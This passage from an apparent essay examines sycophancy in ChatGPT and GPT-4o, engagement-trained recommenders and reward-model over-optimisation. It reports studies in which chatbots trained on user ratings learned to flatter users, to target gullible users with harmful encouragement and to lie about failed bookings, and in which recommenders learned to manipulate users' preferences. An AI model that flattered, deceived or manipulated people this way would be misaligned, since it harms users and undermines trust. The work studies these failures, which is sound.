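Later experiments support the idea that people like sycophantic answers that mislead them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-4o. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them. The forum's own figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts it had judged this way, so any model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would look sycophantic. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used the judgements of paid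 online workers instead.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

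| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who got the critical version, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a difference to these judgements.

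The experiments have no neutral group because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. The experiments also measure intentions after a single conversation. HH's A/B test adds evidence that people actually came back more, though HH differed from other versions in more than its flattery.

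These results are a problem for the proposal to correct engagement data by asking people what they value. Twitter users said they didn't want the angry political tweets that their clicks had brought them, but Cheng's participants said that the sycophantic answers were better, and often described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Their stated preferences, like thumbs-up ratings, would have led a developer towards sycophancy.

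### Heavy use, loneliness and attachment

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for less than a week, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases, but they raise a broader concern about GPT-4o. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how far the people affected would have become ill anyway.

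A trial that preceded the update gives some evidence about ordinary users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

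But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. People randomly assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than those assigned text, but OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that this voice didn't lead to worse outcomes, so time alone may not be to blame. Still, the trial lasted only four weeks, and about six minutes a day is far less than the many hours a day that some people in the Times cases spent.

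According to the same summary, OpenAI's analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional conversations were rare, and that even among heavy users only a small group had many of them. Averages can hide harm to such a small group. Experiments with simulated users also suggest that language models can learn to single out the people who are easiest to influence. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Times puts at 560,000 people. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven people with such signs.

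Emotional attachment to ChatGPT seems to have been growing for almost a year before the April 2025 update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used software to find recurring topics in 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about the chatbot, and measured each topic's share of posts over time. Posts about emotional attachment and about using ChatGPT for therapy both began to rise more steeply around GPT-4o's launch on 13 May 2024. A monitoring method tested on the old posts would have detected the increase by October 2024.

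That date is approximate, because the method allowed a trend to change only on the dates of 12 major releases. A change that began a few weeks before or after the launch would probably have been assigned the same date. OpenAI had also introduced memory in April 2024, and Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise. Forum posts reflect what people think is worth posting about, rather than how they mostly use the product.

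### The case for counting return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But it continued to track how regularly people came back, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

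A chatbot that answers a question quickly has a shorter session, but the user may return with the next question. Subscribers can cancel if they aren't getting much help. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. If they returned only for flattery, they probably wouldn't use it for so many kinds of work.

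However, HH also increased return visits. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, but it can decide well only if it accurately judges the value of earlier visits. People usually know when they have eaten too many potato chips, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly assured that they were right in a quarrel may never find out, and may come back for more advice because the last advice seemed good.

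In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was "less effusively agreeable", and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of the 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on the forum in its first week, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. OpenAI had estimated that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues. The gap partly reflects who chooses to complain, but it also shows that a rare use can matter a great deal to the people concerned.

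In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told the Times that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI had also called its emergency effort against sycophancy that spring a "Code Orange".

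Altman went further in December, when Google's progress led him to declare a "code red". In a memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. The Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. One person who had worked on the model said that this training had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT could be warm without being overly agreeable.

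### After GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, apart from some business uses that ended in April. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but only paying users could choose it. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives OpenAI's figures for February as more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million individual subscribers. If subscribers visited as often as everyone else, roughly 2% of them were still choosing GPT-4o.

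OpenAI said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people still found the new models cold and were trying to recreate GPT-4o on their own computers.

A chatbot can be warmer without being more sycophantic, since in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement changed people's judgement regardless of tone. Their measurements cover models from 2025, so they can't show how sycophantic ChatGPT has been since.

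OpenAI's figures for late 2026 measure its success by users and subscribers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that ChatGPT had missed the company's target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers. DoNews reported that by December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the total may count people with several accounts or devices more than once. The totals also can't show whether ChatGPT gained users because it became more useful, more flattering or simply better known.

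Advertising also gives OpenAI a newer reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. In February 2026, it introduced advertisements on its free plan and on Go, a paid plan, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). A subscriber without advertisements pays the same fee however long their conversations are, and shorter ones cost OpenAI less to provide. With advertisements, a longer conversation can bring in more money, as a longer session does on a social media feed.

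## Simulated systems that learn to change their users

A company that earns money from repeat visits has a reason to train its system on engagement over weeks or months rather than on the next click. Users may benefit, since people tend to visit a site less after it shows them content they regret viewing. But some users may also become more engaged if their tastes change, and a system trained on long-run results can learn to show them whatever changes their tastes. It can learn this without anyone asking it to, simply from data in which people who saw certain items went on to click more.

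### The next click and the total

Suppose a news site shows a reader one article on each of two visits. At first the reader has a 50% chance of clicking a calm article and a 20% chance of clicking a provocative one. Seeing a provocative article gives the reader a taste for the subject, which raises the chance of clicking another provocative article to 90%. Seeing a calm article changes neither chance.

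| Articles shown | Clicks on first visit | Clicks on second visit | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, then calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Provocative, then provocative | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A ranker that maximises the next click shows the calm article on both visits, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. A ranker that maximises total clicks gives up 0.3 clicks on the first visit to gain 0.4 on the second. Over ten visits, it gets 8.3 clicks, compared with 5 for the first ranker.

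Systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count later rewards for somewhat less:

total = clicks on visit 1 + *γ* × clicks on visit 2 + *γ*² × clicks on visit 3 + …

The engineers choose *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. With two visits, the provocative articles give a higher total score only if *γ* is above 0.75, so a technical setting can determine whether changing the reader raises the score.

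A longer horizon can also protect readers. Suppose a misleading headline has a 70% chance of a click today but disappoints the reader, so the chance falls to 20% next time. The next-click ranker shows it and gets 0.9 clicks over the two visits, while the long-run ranker shows honest headlines and gets 1.0. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

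### An incentive that selection uncovers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training a system only on the next click can fail to stop it from learning to change its users. They began with a simple game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn. They trained agents to maximise only their score on the present turn, so the agents should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did.

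The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although the score each one learned from had not changed. Agents that had cooperated earlier tended to have more points when they were compared with the others, so selection favoured them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes led to cooperation without selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

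The second experiment simulated a simple news service. The researchers judged the recommender by how accurately it predicted what each user would click. In the simulation, seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner than with ordinary training. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, there was less change with population-based training than with ordinary training.

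Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a ranking for weeks and keep the one with the best results. Each version stays with its own group of users, so its results include the effects of any change it has caused in them. This selection could therefore favour models that influence users over the long run, even if each model is trained only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

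### Provoking readers to make them predictable

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a recommender with a clear opportunity to influence people's opinions would do so to get more engagement later, which they call "user tampering". Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "moderate left" user began with a 30% chance of clicking left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

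If such a user never changed, 30 left-wing articles would bring 9 clicks on average. If the user had reached the 75% limit by the halfway point, the last 15 articles alone would bring more than 11. With left-wing users, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leaning, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles that they seldom clicked, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to change centrists, since no articles would have changed them in a way that brought more clicks.

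The tampering strategy gained few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude recommender that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it got a similar number of clicks. A company would therefore have lost little by avoiding tampering in this simulation, but training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy.

One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's tastes predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing the real user. But people's interests also change on their own, and a user who had started to care about politics would keep getting a feed chosen for their earlier interests.

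### Keeping the change within bounds

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to forecast such changes before a company launches a new ranking. They train a model on logs of what people were shown and what they chose, and it estimates each person's current preferences and how these would develop under a different ranking. The researchers then compare the forecast with two baselines they consider reasonably safe: the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call the changes that occur under random recommendations "natural" shifts.

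The researchers tested the method on simulated people because they needed to know users' true preferences to check it. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and made users' choices more predictable in some directions than in others, so that a system could gain by shifting users' tastes toward the more predictable directions. The table shows engagement per simulated user, as judged by three sets of preferences.

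| Preferences used to judge | Next-step ranker | Long-run ranker | Long-run ranker with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run ranker scored highest when judged by the preferences users had at the time, which is what an engagement measure would record. Judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The next-step ranker also shifted users' preferences, but by less. The third ranker, which the researchers trained to maximise the sum of all three rows, kept users much closer to both benchmarks.

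The paper describes the loss of engagement from these safeguards as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unrestricted long-run ranker. Few companies would voluntarily accept a loss that large, given that Kuaishou reported a gain of about half a percent in time spent as a success. The next-step ranker may be a fairer comparison, and it got only about 8% more engagement than the safeguarded one.

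In practice, a company would have to rely on the forecasts. When the researchers trained an unrestricted ranker on their learned model of users, the model's forecast for the sum of the three scores was 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. With the safeguards, the forecast was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52. The forecasts correctly showed which ranker was better, but greatly overstated the unrestricted ranker's score.

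### Chatbots that single out a few people

The rankers in these simulations could only choose among existing items. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a chatbot that writes its own replies and learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings of this kind were also used to train ChatGPT's April 2025 update. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on their ratings.

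The conversations covered four situations: a user seeking support with a personal problem, a booking failing because of a technical error, a decision about whether to try something harmful, and political questions. At first, every simulated user rewarded some kind of harmful reply. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence in the support conversations and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

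In a more realistic version of the support conversations, only some of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers gave these "gameable" users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and made the rest independent-minded. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Because the two groups approved of different responses, the chatbot could win approval from both only by telling them apart. The result did not depend on stating outright that the gameable users were gullible.

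Such behaviour is hard to find by testing a model on average users. The model trained on a user population that was 2% gameable scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn a different harmful behaviour. In the booking conversations, it stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

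This danger differs from the one in the simulated feeds. The support conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot exploited weaknesses people already had and didn't need to create new ones. The decisions about trying something harmful came closer to changing the user, because the chatbot influenced what people did and their experience then affected their ratings. However, the researchers call that set-up unrealistic. When they extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, harm did not increase much. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment doesn't settle whether longer conversations would increase harm.

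### The assumed user

All four studies show what an algorithm can learn when users respond in a particular way. In the first three, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results are good evidence that standard training methods will find an opportunity to benefit from manipulation if one exists, but they don't show how often such opportunities exist.

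Different assumptions can lead to milder results. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice that a feed is changing them and deliberately ignore some of its recommendations. Under certain conditions, the recommendations have no direct effect on these users' opinions in the long run, and the users prefer this outcome to following the feed, even though they consume less. Some real users probably resist in this way, while many don't notice that the feed is changing them.

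Newer simulations replace simple rules with language models. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a profile, a memory of past choices and a regular reflection step that updates the profile. The user's choices affect what the recommender offers next. This allows for more varied behaviour, but the results then depend partly on how the language model portrays changing tastes. As with the simulated audiences that judged advertisements and posts, a different set of simulated users might produce different results.

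*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They cover public policy, finance and health, and include some decisions with real stakes. The paper measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether people's beliefs or behaviour change, which matters because a model could use them often and rarely succeed. But it tests finished models, so it doesn't address whether training on users' feedback would teach a model to pick out susceptible people.

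### Twenty-three minutes of recommendations

The largest experiments on how video recommendations affect opinions found little change. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. They used real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and YouTube's own recommendations for those videos.

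In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side. After each video, a "slanted" version of the site offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other, while a "balanced" version offered two from each side. People watched for about 23 minutes on average and answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately afterwards.

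The recommendations clearly affected what people watched. With the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly moved. The researchers found only two significant effects of the slanted version, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative.

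The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. People watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level, and the growing extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates' opinions shifted modestly depending on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion.

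These results count against one assumption in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. If seeing the other side's material hardened people's views, liberals and conservatives on the balanced version should have become more extreme than those on the slanted one, but the only significant difference was in the opposite direction. However, the simulation concerned what people click rather than what they believe, and 23 minutes is a short time for either to change.

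The experiments also could not rule out large effects on a few people. If 2% of participants had moved by 0.3 and nobody else had moved, the average would have shifted by 0.006, but the smallest shifts the first three experiments could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04. A system trained on engagement might learn to find those people. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they rearranged recommendations by a fixed rule and did not train a system to influence anyone.

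Longer exposure can have larger effects. In the seven-week experiment on X, switching to the ranked feed changed some political opinions and raised engagement, but the experiment did not show that the changes in opinion caused the rise in engagement.

A change in a person's feed is also ambiguous evidence that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, explains that a system may rarely show someone a topic because it underestimates their interest, and so never correct its estimate. A temporary campaign that promotes the topic lets the system correct it. The feed then changes permanently, although the person's tastes may have stayed the same. A researcher with only the logs could easily mistake this for an induced preference shift.

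### Where long horizons are in use

Several large companies have trained recommenders to optimise for long-run results. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described this as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Their 2024 paper also cites a short-video service that trained its recommender to bring users back. Liu and colleagues note that platforms reveal little beyond occasional technical papers, so it is harder to establish how long a period today's feeds optimise for.

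A system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimise for long-term results. Kuaishou's OneRec uses reinforcement learning, but its rewards, like X's scores, are based on probable responses to one item at a time. At such companies, long-term results may matter more when managers choose how to weight those responses or decide which version of the system to keep. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection could uncover a hidden incentive.

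Designers who want to account for longer-term effects may use language models. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes proposals for these models to estimate people's satisfaction from their behaviour, or to ask them about their long-term aims. This could correct some of the errors in engagement data, but it may not reveal that a system has changed a person's tastes, because that person may be sincerely satisfied with the result.

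### Which preferences count?

A person's considered judgement may change over months of using a system. The two-visit example shows how much the timing of that judgement matters. Suppose the chance of a click on each article also measured how much the reader valued it.

| Preferences used to judge both visits | Calm articles | Provocative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Those the reader has on each visit | 1.0 | 1.1 |
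| Those the reader had at the start | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Those the reader has at the end | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The first row shows what a system trained on total engagement maximises, and changing the reader scores slightly better there. The change looks very good when judged by the reader's final preferences, because even the first provocative article is then valued according to the new taste. Judged by the reader's initial preferences, the change is worse than leaving their taste alone.

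Whether the initial preferences should take priority depends on the case. If the "provocative" articles were instead lessons in a language that the reader found dull at first and came to love, the numbers would be the same and most people would approve. Always deferring to initial preferences would also hold people to views they might have outgrown. In one example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns.

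Serving people's initial preferences can even lead to changes that they regret. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and find a flaw in each. Considering only the next step still permits clickbait. Using the preferences people would have developed without the system assumes those preferences would have been good, and forbidding any departure from them would rule out most teaching and therapy. Treating one set of preferences as correct requires somebody to choose it. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if every version of the person, changed or unchanged, would consider the result at least as good as having no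 system. That would protect the news reader, whose original self objects to the provocative articles, but in many cases it would prevent the system from doing anything.

The analysis assumes that the designer already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they would change, so better data would not remove the disagreement. The analysis also suggests a weakness in the surveys that platforms use to check their engagement measures. A survey after a year of use reaches people whose tastes the feed may already have shaped, and misses those who left. Surveying the same people before they start, and asking what changes they would welcome, would at least show when their earlier and later preferences conflict.

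## Why more capable AI might make the effects larger and harder to predict

The systems described so far range from Facebook's list of points to chatbots trained on ratings, and several did harm that their makers hadn't expected. The argument that more capable AI will make such effects larger and harder to predict has five premises:

1. Recorded behaviour is only a proxy for what is good for people.
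2. More capable systems find more ways to raise that proxy.
3. Some of those ways leave people worse off.
4. Competition punishes companies that hold back.
5. Nobody can list the harmful ways in advance.

Even if all five are true, the harm might not grow. A stronger system might find ten new ways to raise engagement, nine of which please people, and users could be better off overall. The argument also depends on the harmful ways mattering more as systems improve, which is harder to show.

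The studies of Twitter and ChatGPT leave little doubt that behaviour is an imperfect proxy. Whether stronger systems find more ways to raise engagement depends on what they can do. A ranking model chooses among existing items, so it can do no better than the best item available. Kuaishou's much larger model raised time spent by only about half a percent. A chatbot writes something new each time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the social chatbots it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each. Seven raised engagement, and the largest rise in engagement per active user was 19.4%. The two companies measured different things, and a new product has more room to improve, but the contrast suggests that generating content gives an optimiser more ways to raise engagement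 than ranking existing content does.

### When a higher score starts to do harm

An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself make optimisation harmful. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A post that scores 4 points above average is then worth about 2 points more than average. Choosing posts with higher scores therefore keeps increasing the true value, but only by about half as much as the score.

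The true value falls only if the score becomes misleading at the extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and continues to do so long after extra words have stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how this happens. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score counted as the true one. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and the proxy picked its favourite. This is called best-of-*n* selection, and a larger *n* means stronger optimisation. The true score followed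 a simple curve:

true score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

*d* measures how far the chosen answers are from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the drift measure that Meta used for its ad-writing model. Choosing from 10 answers gives a *d* of about 1.2, and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4. The number *a* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the benefit fades. The table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, and assumes for simplicity that the proxy score rises in step with *d*.

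| Distance *d* | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

The curve's slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is 5 with the round numbers used here for illustration. It returns to zero at *d* = 10. Reaching *d* = 5 by this method would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, and the experiments stopped at 60,000.

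The proxy score rises by 1 point for each unit of distance, both before and after the true score peaks at *d* = 5. If *b* were 0.2, the proxy column would be the same, but the true score would peak at 2.5. To find *b*, somebody has to measure the true score at several distances. With those measurements, they can forecast the true score quite well. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

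Over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models and with those trained on more data. When the researchers compared answer-writing models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. They tested only these two sizes, though, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

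The "true" score in these experiments was itself a model of human approval. A better reward model predicts approval more accurately, but it does not narrow the gap between approval and welfare. Lerman argues similarly that if a feed harms people because it is optimised for the wrong target, longer histories and more accurate predictions will not help and may make the harm worse. This is the best reason to expect harmful methods to matter more as systems improve. A weak optimiser often cannot raise engagement far enough to reach the point where engagement and welfare diverge, but a strong one can go beyond it.

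### Newer measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), fitted those methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem.

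Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is safe to optimise with a given amount of data. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the drift that developers allow (the square of *d*), then roughly:

largest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of *K* and log *M*)

More drift helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. Beyond that, developers risk over-optimisation unless they collect more comparisons, and these bring only small gains. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log *M*, which raises the largest possible gain by about 41%. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and sometimes slightly better. Both grow far more slowly than the number of comparisons.

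More clicks may therefore add little for a company that already has billions of them, which is evidence against the idea that engagement will keep rising with the amount of data. But the formula describes selection among the answers a given model tends to write, so it doesn't limit what a model that writes better answers could add.

Meta's chatbots are an example from a real product. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had been over-optimised, and afterwards aimed to keep this win rate below 65%. Scores from a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had been a warning, as they favoured version 12 only 43.7% of the time.

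Meta caught the problem because its goal was engagement, which it could measure within a week. If version 12 had raised engagement while making people lonelier, it would have passed the same test.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed score for outcomes will tend to do much worse than an agent that knows nothing. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary score would rearrange the world to obtain it. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good results, as does stopping near the peak of Gao's curve.

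The proof concerns settings where almost all possible outcomes are worth very little and the designer can't supply enough information to identify the good ones. A feed of existing videos doesn't match these settings well, because the ranker can reach few outcomes and the company can change the score when it notices problems. A system that could make anything and talk to anyone would match them better.

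### What restraint costs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight of AI to lose ground to companies that give it up. Competition has influenced decisions about engagement, as in OpenAI's "Code Orange", and the Moloch's Bargain experiments suggest that competition can make sales pitches less honest.

How much engagement a company loses through restraint varies, however. Kuaishou curbed content farms without losing watch time, whereas Carroll and colleagues found in simulations that safeguards against shifting users' tastes reduced engagement substantially. Competition gives a company little reason to keep a harmful practice that brings it no benefit. Competition matters most when a practice both harms people and holds their attention, and companies can't tell in advance how many such practices a more capable system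 will find.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

It is hard to predict where the turning point lies. Meta learned its 65% limit by passing it, and that limit applies to one product and one way of training reward models. A new model, a new audience or new data could move it. Companies rarely have the repeated measurements of user welfare they would need to locate a turning point for it.

Developers also find it hard to predict what kind of content optimisation will favour. Emoji became much more common in Meta's chatbot around versions 11 and 12. In a separate experiment, Meta's team hid all emoji from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team also tried training on the lowest-scoring conversations, expecting these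 to be the hardest. Longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality, and the rule picked four times too many role-playing and romantic ones.

Herlihy and colleagues argue that when a generative model is combined with a recommender, developers are less likely to anticipate harms that arise from the combination than harms already known from either system. They cite a study of a restaurant adviser built on a language model, in which names associated with Black people tended to lower the price range of the restaurants it recommended. Nobody had asked for this effect, and a test of average satisfaction might well have missed it. Some of the uncertainty also comes from the audience, and would remain even if the model were perfectly understood. The Music Lab experiment produced different hits from the same songs without any AI.

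The reactions of producers and rivals also make the effects harder to predict, as Facebook's 2018 ranking change showed. AI may shorten each round of adaptation because it lets producers make and test new material faster.

These problems call for different precautions. A company can look for a turning point by measuring welfare in a group of users while it slowly increases the optimisation pressure. It can look for unexpected content by reading large samples of what its system promotes, and better language models should help with this. To learn how producers will react, it has to change the rules and wait, perhaps starting in one country.

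### Culture that evolves faster

Kulveit and colleagues discuss engagement systems as part of a much broader argument. They claim that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. If AI replaces the people they depend on, people will gradually lose influence, even if no AI seizes power.

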